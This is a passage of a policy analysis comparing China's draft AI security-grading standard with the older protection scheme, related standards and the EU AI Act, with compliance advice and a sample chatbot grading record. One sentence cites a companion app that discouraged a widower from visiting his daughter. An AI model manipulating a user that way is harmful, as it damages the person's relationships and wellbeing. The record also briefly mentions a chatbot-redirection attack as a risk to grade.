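The operator grades the system twice, once for the information it holds and once for the service it provides, and keeps the higher result. 广东省计算机信息网络安全协会's *医疗机构信息系统等级保护定级工作指南* (2023), a guide for hospitals in Guangdong province, writes this as a formula:

system's level = max(information score, service score).

Medical imaging counts as a clinical system, and its service score is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the hospital's official tier. A large tier-three hospital's imaging system therefore gets at least Level 3. The same software in a small tier-one hospital has a service score of only 1, although a leak that harmed the public interest would raise its level to at least 2. Harm to individual patients' interests scores 1 however severe it is, so it carries even less weight here than in the national grid.

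If an operator proposes Level 2 or above, outside experts in security and in the operator's field judge whether the level is reasonable, the sector's regulator must approve it, and the police examine the filing. If the police reject the level, the operator has to grade the system again. Operators can assign Level 1 without these reviews.

GB/T 22240 is a recommended standard, but Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, which Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* (2025) reproduces, obliges network operators to follow the scheme. They must name a person responsible for security, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 increased the fines for breaking cybersecurity duties, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026).

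A system's level determines how much protection it needs. *GB/T 22239-2019* (2019), the companion standard, sets out requirements for Levels 1 to 4 in separate chapters and omits the text for Level 5. Each of those chapters adds requirements for cloud computing, mobile systems, connected devices and industrial control, but none for AI. Licensed testing organisations assess systems periodically, according to Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)*.

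央视新闻's *网络数据安全新规今起施行* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a police official described the filings as part of the groundwork for keeping track of the organisations that process data in each area. 钛媒体's *网安监督检查新规发布* (2026) reports that rules in force since 1 October let police follow up an inspection with an order to correct problems, a formal warning letter or a penalty.

Grading a system correctly does not make it safe. After inspecting registered AI services in 2026, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau complained that companies buy security equipment and leave it unused. 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) quotes the bureau as calling this the most common form of empty compliance.

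### What the AI draft borrows and changes

The draft standard and the other method have the same number of levels, and both start with the organisation's own judgment. In both, the highest result determines the grade. These similarities are probably deliberate, since the same committee wrote both methods.

The biggest change is that the draft includes probability. A hospital could argue that its imaging system belongs at a lower level because an attack is unlikely, which the older scheme does not allow because it takes the damage as given. The change keeps far-fetched disasters from pushing almost every application into the top level, but it makes the result depend on an estimate of probability that companies struggle to make.

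The draft also covers harm from a system that nobody has attacked or broken. Suppose the hospital's diagnostic tool runs without interruption and leaks nothing, but puts ten urgent scans a year at the back of the queue. The imaging system's protection level would be 3 however well the tool ordered the queue. The draft would grade the tool as major because of how it orders the queue.

Harm to individuals may also count for more. Many of the draft's ethical and physical risks affect one person at a time, such as an unfair refusal or an injury. If TC260 kept the older scheme's ceiling on private interests, most of these risks could never rise above the second level, and the ethics domain would have little effect on grading. It is unclear from the summaries of the draft whether TC260 kept that ceiling.

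The draft also differs from the broadcasting guide in how it treats shared infrastructure. Under the guide, a cloud platform in principle gets a level at least as high as that of the most important system it hosts. A foundation model can similarly support hundreds of applications, but the draft grades only the applications. The January general principles are closer to the cloud rule because they require the model's developer to have a maturity level that matches each application.

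The most important omission is outside review. Nothing in the summaries corresponds to the older scheme's reviews by experts, the regulator and the police. Requiring all three would be slow for products that change every month, and a police officer may know little about diagnostic software. But the older scheme exempts only Level 1 from review, and TC260 could similarly let companies assign low and general levels without outside review.

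### YD/T 7173-2026: a grade for each risk

This industry standard, in force since 1 November 2026, grades risks one by one. Yicai reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies, and that the industry ministry approved it in July. The departments that develop or use an AI system analyse each risk they identify and rate it low, medium, high or severe. They treat any risk the organisation cannot accept as a "hidden danger" (隐患), which has three grades of its own.

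The standard includes a list of risks, their sources and matching controls. Under the security of application services, for example, it lists failing to tell people what a model can and cannot do, letting unlabelled false content spread widely, and handling personal information without consent.

As Yicai describes it, the standard rates each risk separately and does not combine the ratings into one level for the system. The hospital would have one rating for the queue and another for wrong diagnoses. If it fixed the queue, only that rating would fall, so managers could see what had improved and what still needed work, which a single overall level can hide.

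An overall level is more useful to outsiders than separate ratings. A regulator supervising thousands of applications cannot read 30 ratings for each, but can start with the applications that companies have graded major. A hospital could use the industry standard for the detailed assessment and the draft to report the result. The hospital would need a conversion rule, because four grades do not correspond exactly to five levels, and no such rule has appeared.

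### Two scales that do not measure risk

GB/Z 177-2026 rates how intelligent a device is. The industry ministry, the market regulator and the commerce ministry released it on 8 May 2026. CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* describes its aims as standardising evaluation, encouraging better products and protecting consumers' experience. GB/Z 177-2026 consists of two common standards, which define intelligence and how to test it, and seven for particular kinds of device.

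Companies commission the tests, and an industry association's working group published the first results in July. Of the 70 products that IT之家 lists, 66 reached L3, including every phone, tablet, computer and television. The other four, three sets of earphones and a pair of smart glasses, reached L2. None reached L4, which the ministries intend to define more fully in a later revision. Manufacturers can therefore advertise a high grade as an achievement. The grade indicates danger only in that a more capable device may be able to do more things wrong.

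The June guide for AI assistants rates protection at each stage of an assistant's work, from the user's input to memory, tool use and cooperation with other agents. An L1 assistant has basic safeguards. An L2 assistant also keeps records for auditing and can resist ordinary threats, and an L3 assistant can resist more serious ones as well. 新华网 quotes an expert who worked on the guide as saying that companies, government bodies and individual users can choose a product whose level suits the risk of the setting.

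That advice depends on knowing how risky the setting is, which the draft standard could help establish. A bank that graded its application's risk as major, for example, would look for an assistant with strong protection. But the levels on the two scales don't necessarily correspond. No published source links them, and nobody has shown that L4 protection is enough for a level 4 risk.

Xinhuanet (新华网) published the guide with several partners, so it is not a neutral source on it. Its article also recommends building assistants on authoritative reference material and names its parent news agency as a supplier.

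The labels are easy to confuse. The device scale and the guide both call L4 "collaborative" (协同级), but the device scale means an intelligent product that works with its user, while the guide means security for agents that work with one another. Suppose a bank puts an assistant with L2 protection on an L3 phone and uses it for an application whose risk is at level 4. The phone is intelligent, but the assistant has modest defences and the application is high-risk. Because the three levels measure different things, their average would be meaningless, and a customer could not judge from the phone's rating alone whether to trust the assistant with money.

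### The EU's legal categories

The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into legal categories and attaches duties to each.

The strictest category is a ban. It covers a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Below it come high-risk systems, which a company can identify in two ways:

- The AI is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent check under certain EU product laws. Many medical devices fall into this group.
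- The AI has a use on the Act's list, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Software that filters job applications is an example.

Some other systems have only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Most remaining AI systems have few or no new duties under the Act.

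The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Chinese draft has no known equivalent, so a powerful model not yet in use could be subject to the EU rules but outside the draft's scope.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

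The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much like the draft standard. They differ mainly in who judges the risk and when. European legislators judged whole groups of uses in advance and wrote the results into law. A company then assesses its own product's risks in detail, but a good result does not usually take the product out of the high-risk category. European standards bodies are still working out how to do this assessment, and a draft standard for it, SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated 1 July 2026.

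### The hospital tool in both systems

In the earlier illustration, the queue risk gave the diagnostic tool a grade of major. That grade depended on estimates of how many scans the tool would misplace and how many patients could suffer.

In the EU, the manufacturer would start with the tool's intended purpose. Software that provides information for diagnosis is a medical device, and EU law generally puts it in a class that requires a check by an independent body. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, that requirement makes the tool high-risk, whether it misplaces ten scans a year or none, and whether 200 patients depend on it or 20,000.

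The queue might qualify separately, because the Act's list of uses includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. A tool that orders scans in an emergency department could well count, while one that orders routine scans probably would not. The tool has until August 2028 to comply as a medical device, but it could have duties eight months earlier as a listed use.

If the hospital removed the queue function, which is the most dangerous one, the tool's level would fall under the Chinese scheme. The tool would still be high-risk in the EU, because its diagnostic advice alone puts it in that category.

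The EU's classification is more predictable in other respects. Two manufacturers with similar diagnostic tools should reach the same category, and neither can leave it by giving a more optimistic estimate. But the law itself could change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk rules and relying more on medical device law. If legislators adopted the proposal, it would change the first route.

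### Fixed lists and case-by-case grading

Lists are more predictable than case-by-case grading. A company planning software to screen job applicants can find that use in the Act before it has written any code. To work out its level under case-by-case grading, the company must first estimate probabilities for a product that does not exist yet, and others may still disagree with the result. If 70% of careful assessors would call a harm "possible" and 30% would call it "unlikely", two assessors chosen at random would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Lists have borderline cases too, such as the scan queue, but most products are not among them.

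The advantage of grading is that it can cover products nobody thought of when the rules were written. One example is the companion app that discouraged a widower from visiting his daughter. If the app only exchanges text with him, it doesn't clearly fit any of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act. It might break the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, but otherwise it would mainly have to make clear that it is an AI. Under the Chinese draft, a company that honestly assessed the app's cognitive and ethical risks should notice the problem and raise the app's risk level.

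General-purpose models are a larger example. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act had no specific rules for them, and legislators had to add a chapter after the models became widespread.

郭 and 冯 argue for flexible grading of AI in schools because regulators who act too early or too strictly can stifle a technology, while those who wait may find the risks hard or expensive to control. The two authors want a continuous cycle of monitoring, warning, response and revision instead of static rules. TC260 also lists "risk-oriented and agile governance" among the principles of its 2026 framework.

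But a flexible method adapts only if companies reapply it when something changes, which the January guide does not always require. A list takes longer to change, but an amendment applies to every company at once, including those that would not have reassessed their products voluntarily.

Companies can try to evade either system. Under a list, they can do so by changing how they describe a product. A manufacturer might call its diagnostic tool "workflow software" and tell doctors in the manual not to rely on it. The Act limits this by counting sales material as evidence of the intended purpose, so an advertisement promising to find tumours would undermine the manual. But the Act also leaves a gap, because a listed use can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider first judges whether this exemption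 applies, although it has to document its reasons and cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

Under case-by-case grading, a company can evade a higher risk level by adjusting its estimates. Changing "possible" to "unlikely" could be enough, and an inspector would need accident records or test data to prove the change wrong. By contrast, it takes only a few minutes to check whether software sorts patients. This is a strong argument against leaving everything to the company's judgment in a scheme with no outside review.

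China's older scheme suggests a compromise. GB/T 22240 is a general method, but sector regulators have written their own guides based on it. The energy regulator (国家能源局, 2022) provides for a guide for electricity companies. The broadcasting guide goes further and recommends a level for each kind of system. Broadcasters may choose a higher level but not a lower one, and a network with several functions takes the highest level recommended for any of them. This leaves little room for optimistic estimates, but it also makes the five levels less informative, because almost every recommendation is Level 2 or 3. One is Level 4, and none is Level 1 or 5.

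TC260 could do the same in its sector documents for AI, for example by making "major" the minimum grade for any application that decides the order in which emergency patients are treated. The minimum could also rise with scale, as it does in broadcasting, where the system that puts programmes on air is at Level 4 for a national broadcaster and Level 3 for a county one. Such a rule would raise the minimum for the warehouse agent when it expanded from one site to 300, regardless of how the firm judged its own safety record. Under the broadcasting guide, operators use the general method for kinds of system missing from its tables, and TC260 would need a similar provision for new kinds of AI.

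## How far the standard would bind companies, and how they were advised to prepare

As of early December 2026, the draft standard did not oblige any company to grade its AI applications, because a comment draft has no legal force. The final version will probably be a recommended standard, which companies may lawfully ignore unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires compliance. Such requirements are common enough in China that the label "recommended" is a poor guide to whether companies will follow a standard.

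### Whether it will be a recommended standard

Each Chinese national standard project has a plan number that includes a letter for its status, T for recommended or Q for mandatory. The draft's number would show whether it is recommended or mandatory, but the published summaries omit it. An agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, lists the texts that TC260's working groups discussed at meetings beginning on 31 March. It gives a T number for six of the seven data security drafts at the comment stage, but no number for the three AI security drafts at that stage, including the grading method.

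The other evidence suggests that the standard will be recommended, not mandatory. Nearly all the TC260 standards in SESEC's early 2025 count were recommended. On 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委, 2026) announced 29 new mandatory projects, including the one on AI agents but not the grading method. Its absence proves little, because the grading method was already at the comment stage in the spring, so its project must be older than the list.

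The draft's content is a better clue, and it makes GB/T status very likely, though unconfirmed. A mandatory standard usually sets requirements that a product must meet to be sold lawfully. According to 新华网, the approval draft of the mandatory standard for automated driving contains technical requirements and methods for checking them, including an inspection of the manufacturer's safety file. The grading method is a way to describe a product and sets no requirements that the product could fail.

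### How a recommended standard gains force

The most direct way to make the standard binding would be through a law. The multi-level protection scheme already works this way. Its grading method is only a recommended standard, but operators use it because the Cybersecurity Law requires protection by grade and the police review the result. A single sentence in a future regulation could do the same for AI applications.

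Regulators can also use a standard that no law or regulation cites. Laws often require "necessary measures" against a risk, and inspectors must decide what was necessary. China Briefing observes that recommended standards frequently become the technical benchmark for that decision. The grading method is a good candidate to be used this way, since TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to SESEC's agenda.

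China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises and regulated industries to ask for conformity in their tenders before any law requires it. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China helped draft TC260's January general principles, so two large buyers of software already know how the committee thinks about grading. If either bank asked bidders to state a security level, even a ten-person supplier would have to provide one or lose the contract.

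A company can also bind itself through a contract or a public declaration. If a supplier promises a bank in writing that its chatbot is at the general risk level, and a later assessment rates it relatively serious, the bank could claim breach of contract. China's Standardization Law also makes a company liable if its product falls short of a standard the company has publicly declared it follows.

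### The generative AI standard as a precedent

The best example of a recommended standard that companies can hardly avoid is GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic security of generative AI services.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but they do not explain how to test a model. TC260 filled this gap in March 2024 with a technical document, TC260-003, and two months later published a draft national standard on the same subject. Geopolitechs describes that draft as covering pretraining data, the model and the provider's security measures. The final standard took effect on 1 November 2025.

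A company that wants to launch a chatbot for the public applies to the CAC's office in its province. It submits a security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The office reviews the file and may test the model before passing the application to the national regulator. The company could in theory use a different method of assessment, but it would have to persuade an official that its method was as good as the standard's, and few companies will risk delaying a launch to do that.

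Compliance with TC260-003 was also easy to check, because it set numerical thresholds. The provider had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. In separate tests, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a model that refused everything would fail.

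A pass mark on 1,000 questions separates good services from bad ones fairly well. A model that gives unacceptable answers 8% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing, but at 12% the chance falls to about 3%. The summaries of the grading method describe no comparable test. An official who suspects that a warehouse agent's risk is higher than "relatively serious" could not check the grade by repeating a count, so the grading method would be a weaker benchmark unless TC260 adds measurable criteria.

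There are reasons to doubt how well the filing system works even for chatbots:

- The provider writes its own test questions, so it can train the model to pass them. The regulator's tests reduce this problem only if their questions are different.
- The review takes place mainly before launch, while a provider may change its model every month afterwards.
- The measures exclude systems that an organisation uses internally without offering them to the public.

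The exclusion matters most for grading. Of the three earlier examples, only the bank's chatbot is clearly a public service. If it runs on a model that has already been filed, the bank may need only a simpler registration with the local office. The hospital's diagnostic tool and the warehouse agent would probably need neither filing nor registration, although both are more dangerous. If regulators attached security levels only to the existing filing system, they would see the chatbot's level but not the other two.

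China has far more AI companies than registered models, but many of those companies make chips, sell to other businesses or build on someone else's model. The number of filings therefore does not measure how many companies evade the system.

### Laws and rules that could use a level

China has no comprehensive AI law that could give the five levels a single legal meaning. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a commentary on a government policy from 2026, notes that the State Council's legislative plan for the year called for faster progress on AI legislation, which might produce one general law or several narrower ones. Until then, any legal use of the levels must rely on existing rules.

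Article 16 of the Interim Measures provides the clearest legal basis for using the draft in regulation. It directs the authorities to write rules or guidelines for supervising generative AI by class and grade. The CAC could adopt the draft's five levels for this purpose without waiting for a new law.

Two newer documents cover particular groups. 郭 and 冯 describe a regulation on online content that may harm minors, which eight government departments issued and which took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 9 requires generative AI providers to have safeguards and forbids them to push such content to minors. According to 央广网, the financial regulator's June guidance calls on banks and insurers to grade AI risks and have humans supervise high-risk uses.

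| Law or rule | What it already asks for | What a security level could add |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Protection of information systems by grade | A second grade for the AI running on them |
| Data Security Law | Protection of data by class and grade | A reason to look at how an application uses important data |
| Personal Information Protection Law | An impact assessment before certain uses of personal data | A guide to how thorough the assessment should be |
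| Interim Measures on generative AI | Assessment and filing of some public services | Closer review of higher levels |
| 2026 regulation on content and minors | Safeguards in generative AI services | Stricter safeguards for riskier products used by children |
| 2026 guidance for banks and insurers | Reportedly, supervision of high-risk uses | A definition of "high-risk" |

The right-hand column is speculative. None of these laws or rules is known to refer to the draft.

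The penalties also come from the underlying laws. China Briefing gives the maximum fine under the Personal Information Protection Law as 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A company would face a fine of that size for seriously mishandling data, not for choosing the wrong security level.

An application's risk level could still influence such a case. Suppose the bank's chatbot leaks customers' messages, and the regulator asks whether the bank's precautions matched the risk. If the bank had graded the chatbot as low while most other banks graded similar ones as general, the regulator might conclude that the bank had not assessed the risk carefully. A well-reasoned grade could help the bank show that its assessment was careful.

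### The advice from July 2026

China Briefing advised companies not to wait for the final text. Its recommendations amount to seven steps:

1. List the AI applications the company develops or uses in China.
2. Compare each one with the draft's classification and grading method.
3. Design the product, its scope and its human oversight around a target level.
4. Keep records of the grading and the risk assessments behind it.
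5. Decide in advance which events will trigger a reassessment.
6. Reuse work done for the EU's AI Act, without assuming that the two systems are equivalent.
7. Comment on the draft.

The consultancy behind China Briefing has a commercial interest in this advice, and the article ends with an offer of its help with risk grading and regulatory mapping. It stands to gain if companies start early, and again if they have to redo the work later. The advice may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check each step separately. Law firms would be a useful second opinion, though many of them sell the same kind of help.

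At least the steps on listing risks and keeping records have support from outside the consulting business. Yicai reports that YD/T 7173-2026, the industry standard on AI risk management led by a state research institute, includes a table of assessment methods and reports for recording both the assessment and the response, in addition to its checklist of risks. The institute plans trials in finance and healthcare.

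### Which steps are worth taking now

Listing its AI applications is useful to a company whatever happens to the draft. A company cannot protect personal data, file a chatbot with regulators or answer an inspector if it does not know which systems it runs. The list should include tools that staff have adopted without asking, such as a public chatbot that a recruiter pastes CVs into.

Existing law also gives companies a reason to keep risk records. The Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it handles sensitive data, makes automated decisions about people or hands personal data to an outside processor, and to keep the report for at least three years. A bank that sends customers' messages to a model supplier may well need an assessment already, and could add the security level to the same file with little extra work.

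A written list of reassessment triggers makes it more likely that the software team will tell the compliance team about a major change before it goes live.

Comparing applications with the draft takes little effort, provided the company treats the resulting levels as provisional, since the final criteria could change them. The comparison may reveal a danger that nobody had considered, such as the hospital's queue of unread scans.

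Designing around a target level is much riskier for a company. China Briefing suggests building human oversight into the design to reach a lower level, but oversight may not lower the level if the final method follows the order of steps in the January general principles. Narrowing the application's scope is safer, because a chatbot that cannot move money carries no risk of a wrong transfer under any version of the method.

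It makes more sense for companies to reuse the evidence from their EU compliance work than the conclusions. A European manufacturer of a diagnostic tool will have test results, a list of ways the tool can harm patients and a system for collecting complaints, all of which would help in China. But its EU file would probably not cover the cognitive risks and content rules that China Briefing names among the main differences, so the manufacturer would have to assess those from scratch. The EU's "high-risk" category also does not correspond to any particular Chinese level.

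The comment period probably ended on 13 September 2026, a year before the published deadline. A company that still wants to comment could email TC260's secretariat to ask whether it is accepting late submissions.

### A grading record for the bank's chatbot

A useful record can fit on one page. The example below continues the case of a small bank whose chatbot answers questions about fees and opening hours. The details are invented, and the draft may prescribe a different format.

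| Entry | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| Application | Customer-service chatbot, version 2.3 |
| Method | Comment draft of 15 July 2026, with the bank's own definitions of probability and severity attached |
| Model | Supplier, model name, version and filing number |
| Classification | Finance, public enquiries; content generation; capable, with little autonomy |
| Access | Fee tables and branch hours; no customer accounts or payments |
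| Scale | 200 conversations a day |
| Risk 1 | Quotes a wrong fee: almost certain within a year, small refundable losses, low |
| Risk 2 | An attacker gets it to send customers to a fake login page: rare, a few lose their savings, general |
| Still unknown | Whether customers who write in dialect get worse answers; test due in January |
| Level | General, because of risk 2; provisional until the dialect test |
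| Disagreement | The head of customer service argued for low, since fake login pages threaten every bank |
| Safeguards | The chatbot can link only to the bank's own site; staff read 50 conversations a week |
| Grade again if | It gains any new tool or data; the model changes; use passes 2,000 conversations a day; a customer loses money; TC260 changes the method |
| Responsible | Name, signature, date and next review |

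The entry on method matters because the summaries of the draft do not define "rare" or "general". If the bank records its own definitions, an inspector can see whether a surprising grade came from a mistake about the chatbot or from a different definition of "rare".

The access entry will probably go out of date first. When the software team proposes connecting the chatbot to payments, anyone can see that the record no longer describes the chatbot. The bank would then have to grade the chatbot again and add controls. Besides human review, for example, the June guide for AI assistants calls for the bank to be able to trace each transaction from start to finish, according to 新华网.

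The weekly sample helps test the estimate for the first risk. If the chatbot quotes a wrong fee once in 1,000 conversations, it will do so about 73 times a year. Staff who read 2,600 conversations a year should then expect to find two or three cases. If they find 20, the estimate was far too low.

If the bank records that an attacker could misuse the chatbot and then does nothing, the record becomes evidence against it after an attack. Vague wording, which some managers will choose in response, protects them only a little, because a regulator can also ask why the bank missed an obvious danger. A vague record is also useless to the staff who have to fix the problem. It is better to record a decision next to each serious risk, even if the decision is to accept the risk.

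### When early design saves money

China Briefing argues that changing a live application to lower its risk level will cost far more than designing it well from the start. This is plausible, since a change after launch can mean new tests, retrained staff and renegotiated contracts. But the article gives no figures, and the saving depends on whether the early work lowers the application's level under the final criteria.

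Suppose a feature costs *D* to build now and *R* to add later. Let *p* be the chance that the company will eventually need something of this kind, and *q* the chance that, if it does, the final criteria have changed so much that it has to do the work again at the full later cost. Waiting has an expected cost of *pR*. Building now has an expected cost of *D* + *pqR*. Building now is therefore cheaper when

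*D* < *p*(1 − *q*)*R*.

For example, a supplier of recruitment software could add a screen for confirming each rejection. The screen would cost 200,000 yuan now or 1 million later, and the supplier thinks there is a 50% chance of needing it. If the criteria were certain to stay the same, the right-hand side would be 500,000 yuan and the supplier should build the screen now. With a 50% chance that the criteria change, the figure drops to 250,000 yuan, and the decision is close. With a 70% chance, it is 150,000 yuan, and the supplier should wait.

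The calculation leaves out the benefit to the people affected. If the screen prevents unfair rejections, that may justify building it regardless of the standard. The calculation is most useful for features whose only purpose is to keep a product below a threshold that TC260 has not yet finalized.

The line could well move, because the drafters may want the grading standard to match version 3.0 of TC260's framework, which has one appendix on grading and another on managing the risks of agents. A company designing an agent has more reason to wait than one designing a simple chatbot, because TC260's thinking about agents is changing faster.

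The generative AI standard took about 17 months to go from comment draft to taking effect. At the same pace, the grading standard would take effect in December 2027. The agent standard has a similar schedule, as the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委) allows 18 months for the project, until late December 2027. One precedent is a weak basis for a forecast, but designing early for the standard mainly helps products that will already be running by then, since a company launching a product in 2028 may be able to design it with the final text in hand.

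### Costs for smaller firms

Grading an application has no published price. The nearest guide is China Briefing's figure of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for help with one generative AI filing. If grading cost the same, a firm with ten applications would pay 150,000 to 800,000 yuan. That would be a small expense for a large bank, but at a start-up it could equal or exceed a junior engineer's salary. The real price could be lower, because grading may not involve a regulator or a large set of test questions. It could also be higher for a product like the diagnostic tool, where someone has to estimate harm to patients.

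Most small firms should not pay for outside grading yet. A firm with a few simple applications can fill in a page for each in a day or two, using the checklist in YD/T 7173-2026 to look for risks it has missed. It can save outside help for applications that could injure people or take their money. For these, a doctor or a safety engineer is often more useful than a compliance consultant, because they may know more about the danger.

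Small firms also have less evidence. A firm with three customers cannot say how often its product fails in 100,000 uses, and may know little about the model it bought. It can ask the model's supplier for test results and a list of known weaknesses, preferably before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

TC260 could reduce the burden on small firms by offering them a short version of the method. It already has a draft guideline on protecting personal information written specifically for small organisations, which is listed in SESEC's agenda. An equivalent for AI could include worked examples of common products, so that a shop with an ordinary customer-service chatbot could compare its bot with the example and explain only the differences.
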